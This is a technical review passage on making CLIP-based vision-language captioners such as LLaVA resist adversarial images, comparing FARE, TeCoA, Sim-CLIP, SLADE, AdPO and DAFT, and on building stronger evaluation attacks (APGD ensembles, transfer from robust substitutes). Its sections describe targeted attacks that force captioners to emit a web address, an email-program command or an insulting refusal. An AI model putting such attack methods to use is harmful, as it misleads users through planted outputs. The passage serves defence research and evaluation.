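Here ψ is CLIP's text encoder and t_k is the text for class k. TeCoA trains on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and uses the ordinary classification loss for the correct class y:

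L_TeCoA(x, y) = −log( exp f_y(x) / Σ_k exp f_k(x) )

PGD perturbs each image to raise this loss, and the weight update lowers it.

Schlarmann and colleagues give two reasons why the resulting encoder works poorly in a captioner. The first is that the class texts are fixed. Training pulls each image towards its own class text and away from the other 999, but nothing preserves distinctions that ImageNet's classes don't make. Captions depend on many of these distinctions, such as what people are doing or how many of them there are. TeCoA trained at 4/255 classifies 75.2% of clean ImageNet images correctly, slightly more than the original CLIP's 74.9%. But average accuracy on 13 other datasets falls from 73.1% to 54.2%, and accuracy on a dataset of car models falls from 77.9% to 37.9%.

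The second reason is that the cosine ignores a vector's length. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same cosine with every text, so TeCoA's loss treats them as identical. But a captioner uses the vector itself, and its connecting layer would receive numbers twice as large as those it was trained on. Retraining the connecting layer could fix this, but Schlarmann and colleagues see no easy fix for the fixed texts.

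### FARE and the frozen copy

Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses no text at all. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_org, and trains the new encoder to map every perturbed image to the vector that the frozen copy gives the clean one:

L_FARE(x) = max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ_org(x)‖₂², over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This one loss covers both requirements. The perturbation may be zero, so the distance between the new and old vectors of the clean image can't exceed the maximum. If the loss for an image is 0.04, its clean vector and all its perturbed vectors are within 0.2 of the original vector, so they are within 0.4 of each other. Because the loss compares the vectors directly, it also controls their length.

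FARE needs no labels, so it can be trained on any collection of images. Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet for a fair comparison with TeCoA. They trained CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder for two epochs (passes through the dataset), with 10 PGD steps of size 1/255 per image. They estimate that this took about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. That figure is plausible, since two passes over 1.28 million images with eleven gradient computations each come to about 28 million computations, compared with 12.8 billion for CLIP's 32 passes over 400 million images.

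They chose the learning rate by testing on a smaller encoder. A higher rate raised accuracy on ImageNet images attacked at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2% but lowered clean accuracy on other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%, so they used the lower rate. Replacing the squared distance with the sum of absolute differences made almost no difference.

CLIP's encoder outputs a vector for each patch of the image and one summary vector, the class token. Surprisingly, FARE's loss applies only to the class token, whereas LLaVA uses the vectors of all the tokens, taken from the layer before the last. The loss therefore doesn't directly constrain the vectors that LLaVA uses. These vectors come from the same network, however, and evidently become more stable along with the class token, since the method works. Schlarmann and colleagues report that including all the tokens in the loss took more memory and computation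 without improving results.

### What the theorem guarantees

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if fine-tuning moves an image's vector only slightly, its cosine with any text also changes only slightly:

|cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ_org(x), ψ(t))| ≤ min(2/‖φ_org(x)‖, 2/‖φ(x)‖) · ‖φ(x) − φ_org(x)‖

Suppose the original vector has length 10, the new one is slightly shorter, and they are 0.5 apart. No cosine can change by more than 0.1, so the correct class's lead over the runner-up can shrink by at most 0.2. The correct class stays ahead if it leads by 0.25, but might not if it leads by only 0.15.

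The theorem explains why FARE keeps most of CLIP's ability to classify clean images. It doesn't guarantee that the distance will be small for a new image, since training reduces that distance only on the training images. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to captions, because a captioning model doesn't generate words by cosine similarity.

The result also doesn't guarantee robustness. The same proof would work with a perturbed image's vector in place of φ(x), so an upper bound on the FARE loss would limit how much any attack could change the cosines, but PGD gives only a lower bound on that loss.

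### The 2024 results

Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B and ran an ensemble of white-box APGD attacks on the complete captioner. A fine-tuned encoder has no separate filter or random step, so an attacker with the weights has the whole defence. These were the CIDEr scores on COCO, where the number after each method is its training budget in units of 1/255:

| Encoder | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
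|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA-2 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 |
| FARE-4 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 |

FARE-4 scores higher than TeCoA-4 in every column, by 14.1 points on clean images and 5.6 at the larger attack budget. Under attack, the undefended captioner scores about as low as if its captions were unrelated to the images. FARE-4's 40.9 at the larger budget is therefore a real gain, though it is only 40% of its score on clean images. These figures date from 2024 and are best read as a baseline for later methods.

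The defence did much better in the targeted test described earlier, which used 10,000 APGD steps at 4/255. The target texts included a web address and a command for an email program. Only TeCoA-4 and FARE-4 withstood all 150 attempts. Of the encoders trained at 2/255, TeCoA-2 failed five times and FARE-2 three times. Even if the attempts were independent, no successful attacks in 150 attempts would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2%.

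In *SLADE*, Hossain and Imteaj ran targeted attacks at 4/255, using two target texts on each of ten images. TeCoA-4 withstood all 20 attacks at 1,000 steps, but three succeeded at 20,000 steps. FARE-4 withstood all 20 even at 20,000 steps, though the CIDEr score of its captions fell from 88.4 to 82.7.

### The price of a larger training budget

A developer controls the balance between clean and robust scores mainly through the perturbation budget used in training. Going from FARE-2 to FARE-4 lowers LLaVA's score by 7.5 points on clean images and raises it by 9.9 under attack at 4/255. FARE-4 therefore has the higher weighted average, as defined earlier, only if more than 43% of the images are adversarial. A developer who cares mostly about planted messages may still prefer FARE-4 because fewer attacks succeeded against it in the targeted test.

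Training an encoder on larger perturbations doesn't always make the captioner more robust. In OpenFlamingo, FARE-4 scores lower than FARE-2 both on clean images (74.1 vs. 79.1) and under attack at 2/255 (30.9 vs. 34.2). It scores higher only under attack at 4/255 (22.8 vs. 19.5).

The conflict arises in FARE's loss when two training images are so similar that a third image z lies within the budget of both. The encoder should then give z the original vector of the first image and also that of the second. The best compromise is the midpoint, where the two squared distances still add up to half the squared distance between the original vectors. Whole photographs are rarely this similar, but small details can be. Faint lettering on a sign may differ from a blank surface by only a few levels of brightness, and an encoder that gives the same vector despite such changes can't also encode the lettering.

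LLaVA's scores on questions about images fit this explanation. On TextVQA, where the answers depend on reading text in the picture, its clean accuracy falls from 37.1% with the original encoder to 27.6% with FARE-4 and 20.7% with TeCoA-4. On VQAv2, a set of more general questions, it falls less, from 74.5% to 68.3% with FARE-4 and 63.2% with TeCoA-4. With FARE-4, LLaVA thus loses about a quarter of its accuracy on TextVQA and a twelfth on VQAv2.

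Captions of clean images also become vaguer or wrong. The original LLaVA captions one image "A busy city street filled with people and traffic", but with TeCoA-4 it describes a large group of people standing in a parking lot. With FARE-4 it correctly captions the image "A busy street with many people and cars".

Mistakes about which objects are present also become more common. POPE tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in a picture. Its F1 score combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that get a "yes". On clean images, LLaVA scores 84.5 with its original encoder, 80.8 with FARE-2, 76.3 with FARE-4 and 72.2 with TeCoA-4. Schlarmann and colleagues treat the drop as added hallucination, meaning that the model describes objects that aren't there. That is probably part of it, but F1 also falls when a model misses objects that are there,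 and the score can't separate the two errors.

### Sim-CLIP and SLADE

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replace FARE's distance with a cosine. They pass the clean image and its perturbed version through the same encoder, an arrangement called a Siamese network, and train it to make the two vectors point in the same direction. With c for the clean vector and p for the perturbed one, the loss is

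L = −½ [ cos(p, stop(c)) + cos(c, stop(p)) ]

"Stop" means that training treats that vector as a constant when it computes the gradient. Without the stop, the encoder could learn to give every image the same vector, which would bring the loss to its minimum of −1 but make the encoder useless. The two researchers observed this collapse early in training when they removed the stop from SLADE. FARE doesn't need the stop because its frozen targets differ from image to image.

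Their argument against FARE's distance is weak. They object that distances between vectors become nearly uniform in high dimensions, but for vectors of length 1 the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos, so the cosine has the same problem. They also object that the distance favours similarity between pixels, but FARE compares only the encoder's output vectors.

Sim-CLIP's loss also lacks two constraints that FARE added. It ignores vector length, which was the second fault in TeCoA, and it compares the perturbed vector with the current encoder's clean vector, so it doesn't keep the clean vector close to the original CLIP's. The short training and low learning rate may keep the encoder close to its starting point anyway. Hossain and Imteaj report a clean COCO score of 122.3 for the version trained at 4/255, slightly above the original encoder's 121.9.

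SLADE aligns clean and perturbed images patch by patch as well as through a global vector. This could help a captioner that uses the patch vectors, which FARE's loss does not include. Hossain and Imteaj got the best results when they gave the patch term a weight of 0.6. The encoder lost fine detail when they used only the global term, and information about the scene as a whole when they used only the patch term. This somewhat conflicts with Schlarmann and colleagues' report that using all the tokens brought no improvement, although the two losses also differ in other ways.

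### AdPO

Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, bring the language model into the training but still update only the encoder. They borrow preference optimization, a method that developers use to make a language model favour the answers people prefer. In AdPO nobody has to rate anything. The model captions the clean image x and the attacked image x′, and training treats the first caption, y, as preferred and the second, y′, as rejected:

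L₁ = −log σ( β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] − β log [π(y′ | x′) / π₀(y′ | x′)] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, σ(u) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and β is 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the good caption and halves the probability of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.626.

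This loss has a gap. The model can lower it by making the bad caption for the attacked image unlikely and writing a different bad caption. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second loss, which raises the probability of the good caption given the attacked image:

L₂ = −Σₜ stop(pₜ) · log pₜ

where pₜ is the probability of the t-th token of the good caption, given x′ and the earlier tokens. The weight stop(pₜ) reduces the influence of tokens that the model finds very unlikely, which would otherwise dominate the gradient. In an ablation that appears to use VQAv2, leaving out this weight lowered accuracy under attack from 52.3% to 41.1%.

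Liu and colleagues perturbed the training images with the same kind of attack on the encoder's vectors as in FARE, at 2/255. To save computation, they trained the encoder inside a small captioner with a 450-million-parameter language model and then moved it to LLaVA-1.5-7B. The encoder had therefore never been used with LLaVA's language model before the test.

AdPO withstood all 100 targeted attacks at 4/255 with 10,000 APGD steps (five target texts, each tried on 20 images). Liu and colleagues also found that when the target text was close to a correct description, the attack could make the model describe people "walking down" a street as "playing on" it, or a frisbee as a plate. Users are less likely to notice these errors than an announcement about the stock market, and a targeted test that uses only unrelated texts can miss them.

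### DAFT

DAFT (dual adversarial fine-tuning) keeps FARE's loss and adds human captions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, published in July, train it on COCO because ImageNet has no established set of captions. For each perturbed image, they take its own caption and, from the other captions in the batch, the one whose vector is most similar to the image's. The added loss is

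max( cos(image, wrong caption) − cos(image, right caption) + 0.2, 0 )

If the cosine is 0.30 for the right caption and 0.25 for the wrong one, the loss is 0.15. It reaches zero only when the right caption's cosine is at least 0.2 higher. The total loss is this term plus half the FARE loss, and PGD creates the training images by maximizing the same total.

Most of the robustness comes from the FARE loss. Under attack at 2/255, the average CIDEr on COCO and Flickr30k was 39.2 with the FARE loss alone, 30.1 with the caption loss alone and 41.5 with both. When Wang and colleagues combined the FARE loss with class labels instead of captions, the score was 26.3. This is good evidence for the first objection to TeCoA, because class labels made the encoder worse for captioning even when the FARE loss was used to preserve the original vectors.

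### The attacks behind the claimed gains

All four methods beat FARE in their inventors' own tests. The table gives the CIDEr scores on COCO under untargeted attack at 4/255. The captioner was LLaVA-1.5-7B for every method except SLADE, which was tested with the 13B version.

| Method | Attack | Original CLIP | FARE | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-CLIP | ℓ∞ attack on 500 images | 13.5 | 83.5 | 90.3 |
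| SLADE | ℓ∞ attack | 17.5 | 90.5 | 96.3 |
| AdPO | APGD, 100 steps per reference caption, 500 images | 3.1 | 31.0 | 47.6 |
| DAFT | APGD, 100 steps at half precision, then 100 at single precision, 1,000 images | 4.1 | 45.2 | 48.1 |

The attacks on Sim-CLIP and SLADE look too weak to support the scores in the last column. They left the undefended captioner with 13.5 and 17.5 points, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues' attack reduced it to 3.1. The weaker attacks probably left the defended models with inflated scores too. FARE's score of 83.5, about twice what its inventors found, also suggests this. Sim-CLIP might keep its 6.8-point lead under a stronger attack, but this test can't establish that.

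AdPO makes the most striking claim. Its clean score is 115.3, against 115.5 for the original encoder, so it would avoid nearly all of the usual loss in clean performance. But the scores for CLIP, TeCoA and FARE match those in the 2024 paper to the last digit, which suggests that Liu and colleagues copied them. If so, AdPO's reported gain includes any difference between the two papers' attacks. The FARE row is also for FARE-2, which is a fair match for training budget, but FARE-4 scored 40.9 at 4/255, which cuts AdPO's lead there from 16.6 points to 6.7.

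AdPO's scores at larger budgets are also odd. CIDEr falls by 21.3 points between 2/255 and 4/255, but by only another 5.1 between 4/255 and 8/255. An attack that was too short for the larger budget could produce this pattern.

DAFT has the smallest gain but the best-controlled comparison, because Wang and colleagues retrained the other methods on COCO at the same budget and attacked every captioner in the same way. DAFT gains 2.9 points over FARE at 4/255 and loses 2.5 on clean images (105.3 against 107.8). On Flickr30k it gains 1.2 and loses 1.4. Training FARE with a larger budget gives a similar trade-off at 4/255. Going from FARE-2 to FARE-4 gained about 1.3 points for each clean point lost, and DAFT gains about 1.2. At 2/255 DAFT does better, gaining 3.0 points for the same 2.5 clean points lost, while going to FARE-4 gained 3.5 and lost 7.5. Captions therefore seem to help somewhat against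 faint perturbations. A stricter test would compare DAFT with a FARE encoder that has the same clean score.

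## Why a fixed set of adversarial images overstates a defence

Testing several defences takes the least computation when researchers attack the undefended captioner once, save the adversarial images, and give the same images to every defended version. The attack finds these images by searching for ones on which the original captioner fails, so a captioner that differs from the original may describe them correctly without being any harder to attack.

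Each saved image is one of many versions that the perturbation budget allows. The defended captioner can't score lower on it than on the worst allowed version, so a fixed set gives only an upper limit on robustness. It can show that a defence fails, but not that it works. A direct attack, which the evaluator optimizes against the defended captioner, also gives only an upper limit, though usually a much lower one.

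### Why a changed model is not fooled

A small perturbation δ changes a model's loss by roughly Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of the original model's gradient, that model's loss rises by

ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|

If the defended model has the gradient hᵢ, the same perturbation changes its loss by

ε Σᵢ hᵢ · sign(gᵢ)

Suppose all the gradient values have the same size in both models, but their signs agree for only 55% of the pixel values. On the defended model, 55% of the changes raise the loss and 45% lower it, so the loss rises by only 10% as much as on the original. An attacker who instead used the signs of h, the defended model's gradient, would get the full rise. The two models are equally vulnerable, but the saved images make the defended one look ten times less sensitive. If the signs agreed for half of the values, the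 images would have no effect. Real attacks take many steps and the loss doesn't change linearly, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

Evaluators can tie the images even more closely to the original model by using its responses to guide the attack. On COCO, Schlarmann and colleagues attack each image with up to five human captions in turn, stop once the model's caption scores below 10, and start the final attack from the perturbation that did the most damage.

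### The same images with four fine-tuned encoders

Schlarmann and colleagues ran both kinds of test on LLaVA at 4/255. For the fixed sets, they reused images that they had made against OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, both with the original CLIP encoder. These are the CIDEr scores on COCO:

| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean images | Images made against OpenFlamingo | Images made against LLaVA | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
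| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA-2 | 98.4 | 102.5 | 105.7 | 30.3 |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 | 115.9 | 115.5 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 | 93.5 | 95.7 | 35.3 |
| FARE-4 | 102.4 | 108.8 | 105.3 | 40.9 |

On the images made against LLaVA, replacing the original encoder with FARE-4 raises the score from 3.1 to 105.3, a gain of 102.2 points. Under direct attack the gain is 37.8 points, so nearly two thirds of the apparent gain disappears, although the rest is still substantial.

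All four fine-tuned encoders score 2.9 to 7.4 points higher on the adversarial images than on clean ones. The 500 attacked images were probably somewhat easier to caption than the full set used for the clean scores, since the perturbations are unlikely to have improved the captions. This difference in difficulty could hide a small loss caused by the perturbations.

The fixed sets also change which defence looks best. On the images made against OpenFlamingo, the fine-tuned encoders rank in the same order as on clean images, with FARE-2 first and FARE-4 second. Under direct attack, FARE-4 leads by 5.6 points and FARE-2 falls to third. When OpenFlamingo is the captioner being tested, FARE-2 ranks first of the four on images made against the undefended version (85.5) and last under direct attack (19.5). However, the four scores under direct attack are only 3.3 points apart.

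One would expect this if the saved images hardly affect any of the four. The test then mostly measures clean caption quality, which tends to fall as developers train for more robustness. Anyone choosing an encoder this way would tend to pick the one that had changed just enough for the old perturbations to stop working.

### Captioners that need no defence to pass

The first row of the table provides a control. LLaVA with the original encoder scores 25.5 on images made against OpenFlamingo but 3.1 on images made against itself. The two captioners share CLIP's encoder and differ only in their language models and connecting layers, neither of which is a defence. The 22.4-point difference therefore comes from making the images against a different model and is not evidence of robustness. The effect is smaller in the other direction, with OpenFlamingo scoring 8.3 on images made against LLaVA and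 1.1 on images made against itself.

A different encoder can matter much more, even if nobody trained it to resist attacks. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed adversarial images using only CLIP's encoder, without the language model or any captions. At 16/255, these images lowered the CIDEr score of Qwen-VL from 138.5 to 131.2 and that of mPLUG-Owl2 from 132.3 to 124.9. Both captioners use encoders other than the attacked one, and they kept about 95% of their clean scores without any defence. A third, MiniGPT-4, fell from 96.7 to 55.2, so a different encoder doesn't always help this much.

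Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, swapped the roles of defended and undefended models. They made adversarial images against several versions of LLaVA and tested every version on every set, using 500 images for clean and attacked scores alike. One version, Robust-LLaVA-G, has a large encoder whose developers trained it on adversarial images from the start. At 4/255, the CIDEr scores on COCO were:

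| Images made against | Original CLIP | FARE-4 | Robust-LLaVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| (clean images) | 126.5 | 117.3 | 110.4 |
| Original CLIP | 3.0 | 117.4 | 110.3 |
| FARE-4 | 88.8 | 35.4 | 108.2 |
| Robust-LLaVA-G | 122.9 | 112.0 | 76.8 |

Each version does worst on the images made against it. The images made against the original CLIP version have no measurable effect on FARE-4, while attacking FARE-4 directly lowers its score by about 82 points. This supports the explanation that the fixed sets in Schlarmann and colleagues' test barely affected the fine-tuned encoders.

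The last row shows how misleading a fixed set can be. Suppose a developer began with Robust-LLaVA-G, saved the images that fooled it, and then tested the original CLIP encoder on them as a defence. The score would rise from 76.8 to 122.9, even though the developer had replaced the most robust of the three encoders with the least robust.

All these versions use the same language model, but adversarial images transferred poorly between unrelated encoders. This fits the control above, where two captioners had the same encoder but different language models, and images made to attack either one badly damaged the other's captions. A fixed set is therefore most misleading when a defence changes the encoder, as FARE and TeCoA do.

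### What a fixed set can support

Fixed sets save a lot of computation. Mei and colleagues estimate that LLaVA takes 1.33 hours to caption COCO's clean images, while an ensemble of white-box attacks takes 41.9 hours. At that rate, attacking five encoders separately would take about 210 hours, compared with about 47 hours for attacking one and reusing its images on the other four.

They also make results easier to repeat. Anyone who has the saved images can check the captions without reproducing the attack's code, random starts and numerical precision. For a commercial model that returns only text, transfer is one of the few tests outsiders can run. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) compares eight attacks on 15 victim models, using the same 1,000 pairs of source and target images for every attack. Reusing inputs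 is a sensible way to compare attacks because none of them starts with easier pictures.

Some real attacks also resemble a test with a fixed set of images. Someone who wants to mislead many readers may compute adversarial images against a popular public captioner, publish them and never learn which users have installed a different encoder. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes a similar attacker, who has full access to the model but doesn't know how the user alters each image before captioning. Images made against the undefended model are a suitable test of a defence against such attackers, as long as the evaluator states that the test assumes the defence is secret.

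A fixed set of adversarial images can support the claim that images made with a specified attack against a specified model, within a stated budget, lower the defended captioner's score by no more than a stated amount. For FARE-4, the evidence supports the claim that APGD images made at 4/255 against LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder do almost no harm. Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that the transfer attack "is no longer successful", which is fair for the images they tested, and they also ran direct attacks.

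The evaluator should score captions of the clean versions of the same images, and should also test an undefended captioner with a different encoder on the adversarial images. If the undefended captioner does nearly as well as the defended one, as Qwen-VL might, the defended model's score is weak evidence that the defence works.

### Attacks built to transfer

Even this limited claim holds only for the attack that made the images. An ordinary attack follows one model's gradient closely, including details that no other model shares. Attackers who want their images to fool other models too can average the gradient over nearby versions of the image or over several models, which favours perturbations that don't depend on those details.

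The difference can be large. In a benchmark on image classifiers, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made images on the same network, ResNet-50, with many different attacks at 16/255. I-FGSM, an iterative attack much like PGD, fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, and GRA, an attack designed for transfer, fooled it on 97.5%. Their success rates against three defences were:

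| Defence | I-FGSM | GRA |
|---|---|---|
| HGD (a network that removes perturbations) | 5.9% | 73.6% |
| DiffPure (cleaning with a diffusion model) | 8.7% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial training | 39.7% | 49.7% |

HGD looks like an excellent defence and adversarial training a poor one on the I-FGSM images, but adversarial training does better than HGD on the GRA images. The rates count every misclassified image, even those the classifier would get wrong without an attack, which may explain why the rate for adversarial training is so high even on the I-FGSM images. These are classifiers rather than captioners, and the budget is larger than in most captioning tests. But neither attack used the defended models' gradients, so the attacker's lack of access doesn't explain the weak result for I-FGSM.

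In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues tested captioning with images built to transfer from six encoders at once, also at 16/255. GPT-4 judged whether each description named the main object. Their two robust captioners had 10% to 12% higher accuracy than captioners using the closest other robust encoders. This is better evidence than a test with images made on a single model, but it comes from only 100 images, and the six source encoders were apparently all ordinary.

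### A robust model as the substitute

Attackers can also choose a substitute that resembles the defended encoder more closely than plain CLIP does. An attacker who suspects that a captioner uses FARE, for example, can compute images on TeCoA. Mei and colleagues tested this on COCO at 8/255, with an attack that makes the encoder's patch vectors for the perturbed image as different as possible in direction from those for the clean one:

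| Images made on | LLaVA with original CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA-4 | LLaVA with FARE-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (clean images) | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
| Original CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 |
| TeCoA-4 | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 |
| FARE-4 | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 |

LLaVA with FARE-4 loses only two points on adversarial images generated using plain CLIP, but more than three quarters of its score on those generated using TeCoA-4. The attacker in the second case never used FARE's weights or LLaVA's language model. The attack's perturbation budget is twice the 4/255 used to train FARE-4, so the loss would probably be smaller at 4/255.

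The images made on TeCoA-4 do more damage to FARE-4 than the images made on FARE-4 itself, so the attack on FARE-4 didn't find the worst perturbation for its captions. The attack maximizes the change in the encoder's vectors, and some large changes in those vectors may have little effect on the caption. Even with access to the defended model, an attack can be a weak test if it optimizes the wrong quantity.

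Mei and colleagues conclude that adversarial images usually transfer better when they are made on more robust encoders. They tracked how far the vectors moved during each attack and found that images made on FARE also moved plain CLIP's vectors a long way, but images made on CLIP hardly moved FARE's. Their explanation is that small, superficial changes are enough to fool CLIP but have little effect on a robust encoder, so the attacker has to alter features that other encoders use too. The results for MiniGPT-4 support this, as at 16/255 it scored 55.2 on images made on CLIP and 8.9 on images made on FARE.

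The *Robust-LLaVA* results suggest that the rule doesn't always hold. The original CLIP version scored 122.9 at 4/255 and 113.8 at 8/255 on images made against Robust-LLaVA-G, which is more robust than FARE-4, but only 88.8 and 44.9 on images made against FARE-4. FARE-4 started from CLIP's own weights, unlike Robust-LLaVA-G's encoder, so a substitute's similarity to the target seems to matter at least as much as its robustness. The two papers also optimized different quantities, which may explain some of the disagreement.

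Schlarmann and colleagues have published FARE's weights, so an attacker who guesses that a captioner uses one of their encoders can download it and attack it directly instead of using a substitute model.

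## Building an attack that is strong enough

Having the defended captioner's weights doesn't guarantee that an attack finds the images on which the captioner does worst. If s(x + δ) is the score of the caption for a perturbed image, the true robust score is the average over all images of

min s(x + δ), over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Nobody can compute this minimum exactly for a captioner with billions of parameters. An attack finds only one allowed perturbation per image, so every measured robust score is an upper bound on the minimum, and a better attack can only lower the score.

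A weak attack also exaggerates the gain from a defence. Even a mediocre attack usually brings the undefended captioner's score close to the minimum, so almost all of the further drop under a stronger attack is in the defended captioner's score.

### How APGD chooses its steps

Plain PGD uses one step size throughout, which the evaluator has to guess. If the step is too large, the attack keeps overshooting the best perturbation, and if it is too small, the attack runs out of steps before reaching it. Croce and Hein introduced APGD in 2020 to remove this choice. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows.

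At each step, APGD first computes the image z to which PGD would move. It then mixes this move with the previous one:

next image = clip( x + 0.75 · (z − x) + 0.25 · (x − previous image) )

The last term is the momentum. The pixel from the earlier example has an original value of 120 and a budget of 4/255. If it rose from 118 to 121 at the last step and its gradient is now negative, a step of 4/255 would move it to 117 under PGD, but to 121 − 3 + 0.75 = 118.75 under APGD. A single misleading gradient therefore has less effect on the attack.

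APGD checks its progress at checkpoints, which in a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if it kept the step size at the last checkpoint and has found no higher loss since. After halving, it continues from the image with the highest loss so far. The checkpoints depend on the planned length of the run, so a 5,000-step attack stopped after 100 steps is weaker than a complete 100-step run because it is still using its largest steps.

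The starting step size is one of the few settings left to choose. The default is 2ε, but Schlarmann and Hein cut it to ε because this made the attack stronger. A likely reason is that a step of 2ε always takes a pixel to the edge of its range. In the example, a step of 2ε could only put the pixel at 116 or 124 before the momentum is mixed in, whereas a step of ε can take it from 124 back to 120.

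APGD isn't always the strongest attack. When Cui and colleagues ran 20-step attacks on LLaVA's encoder at 8/255, plain PGD left 13.1% of captions correct and APGD left 15.7%. Twenty steps give APGD little time to benefit from reducing its step size.

### Hundreds of steps or thousands

Schlarmann and Hein measured the effect of the number of steps on undefended OpenFlamingo, using 100 COCO images at 1/255:

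| APGD steps | CIDEr, untargeted attack | Success, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.6 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83% |

The untargeted attack does most of its damage in the first 100 steps but gains another 3.8 points between steps 1,000 and 5,000. The targeted attack has no successes within ten steps, and most of its successes come after step 100.

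Undefended LLaVA shows the same effect. In a targeted test with six texts and 25 images each, Schlarmann and colleagues succeeded in every attempt at 2/255 with 10,000 steps, but in only 59.3% with 500. The rate at 500 steps varied greatly between texts, with "You are too stupid. I will not answer anymore" appearing for all 25 images and a command for an email program for only seven. Testing at 2/255 with only 500 steps would therefore make an undefended captioner appear to resist two in five attacks.

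At 4/255, 500 steps were enough for all 150 attempts. The number of steps an attack needs thus depends on the budget, and a number that works at a large budget may be too low at a small one. It probably also depends on the defence, since Hossain and Imteaj found no successful attacks on TeCoA-4 at 1,000 steps but three at 20,000.

### The caption to attack, the loss and the precision

An untargeted attack lowers the probability of a true caption, and COCO provides five per image. Schlarmann and Hein picked one of them for each image. This choice matters because the captioner can avoid the attacked words and still describe the image correctly. Suppose an image has the references "a brown dog on a sofa" and "a puppy asleep on the couch". An attack on the first may make "dog" and "sofa" improbable, but the captioner can then write "a puppy on a couch" and score well against the second. An attack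 on the second might have removed the animal from the caption altogether. The evaluator can't tell in advance which reference will work best, so it is safest to try them all.

The usual loss, −log p, produces only a small gradient for words that the captioner is confident about. Its gradient with respect to a word's score (the number that the model converts into the probability p) has size 1 − p. A word with a probability of 0.9999 therefore contributes almost nothing, although it may be the word that the attacker most needs to change. A loss that compares the scores directly, as Show-and-Fool's does, avoids this problem. An evaluator can also try to make the model give a specific false answer, instead of any answer other than the true one. For questions about images, Schlarmann and colleagues add targeted attacks that try to make the model answer "Maybe" or "Word".

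Low numerical precision can round small gradients to 0. Half precision stores each number in 16 bits, compared with 32 for single precision, and keeps only about three significant digits. If the software computes probabilities at half precision, a probability p of 0.9999 rounds to 1, and 1 − p becomes 0. Gradient values below about 0.00000003 also round to 0, and the attack doesn't change a pixel whose gradient is 0. Single precision avoids most of these losses but takes more time and memory.

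### An ensemble that drops the broken images

Schlarmann and colleagues combined these choices in an attack ensemble that uses the expensive settings only where the cheap ones fail. For each COCO image, it works as follows:

1. Run 100 steps of APGD at half precision against the first human caption, then let the captioner describe the attacked image and compute the CIDEr score.
2. If the score is below 10, stop attacking this image. Otherwise repeat the first step with the next human caption, until the score falls below 10 or all five captions have had their turn.
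3. If the image still scores 10 or more, pick the human caption whose attack left the lowest score.
4. Attack that caption again at single precision, starting from the perturbation already found for it.

The threshold is 2 on Flickr30k, where scores are lower. Both thresholds are below a tenth of LLaVA's clean score.

Attacking only the images that remain unbroken can save a lot of computation. For example, if there are 200 images and each half-precision attack breaks 60% of those that remain, the five rounds process 200, 80, 32, 13 and 5 images. That is 330 in all, compared with 1,000 if every round attacked every image, and only two images need the single-precision attack. Each round breaks fewer images when the captioner is robust, so attacking it takes longer.

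An ensemble of attacks is stronger than its members because it keeps the worst result for each image. If one attack leaves two images with scores of 100 and 0, and another leaves them with 0 and 100, each attack averages 50 but the ensemble averages 0. Comparing only the averages of the two attacks would not reveal this.

The threshold can make the ensemble's final average a few points too high, because an image that drops out with a score of 9 might have fallen to 0 under further attack. This hardly matters when a defended captioner scores 40, but an evaluator should lower the threshold before ranking two defences that both score about 10.

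### Five hours against forty minutes

The ensemble's inventors compared it with the older attack by Schlarmann and Hein, which uses single precision and one human caption. Both attacked OpenFlamingo on 200 COCO images. The CIDEr scores were:

| Encoder and budget | Older single attack | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, 2/255 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| Original CLIP, 4/255 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| FARE-4, 2/255 | 67.9 | 30.4 |
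| FARE-4, 4/255 | 55.6 | 21.7 |

The older attack took 5 hours and 8 minutes on average, and the ensemble took 40 minutes. At 4/255, the ensemble cut the defended captioner's score by a further 33.9 points. The gain from replacing the original encoder with FARE-4 shrank from 52.7 points to 20.6, so about three fifths of the original gain existed only because the older attack was too weak.

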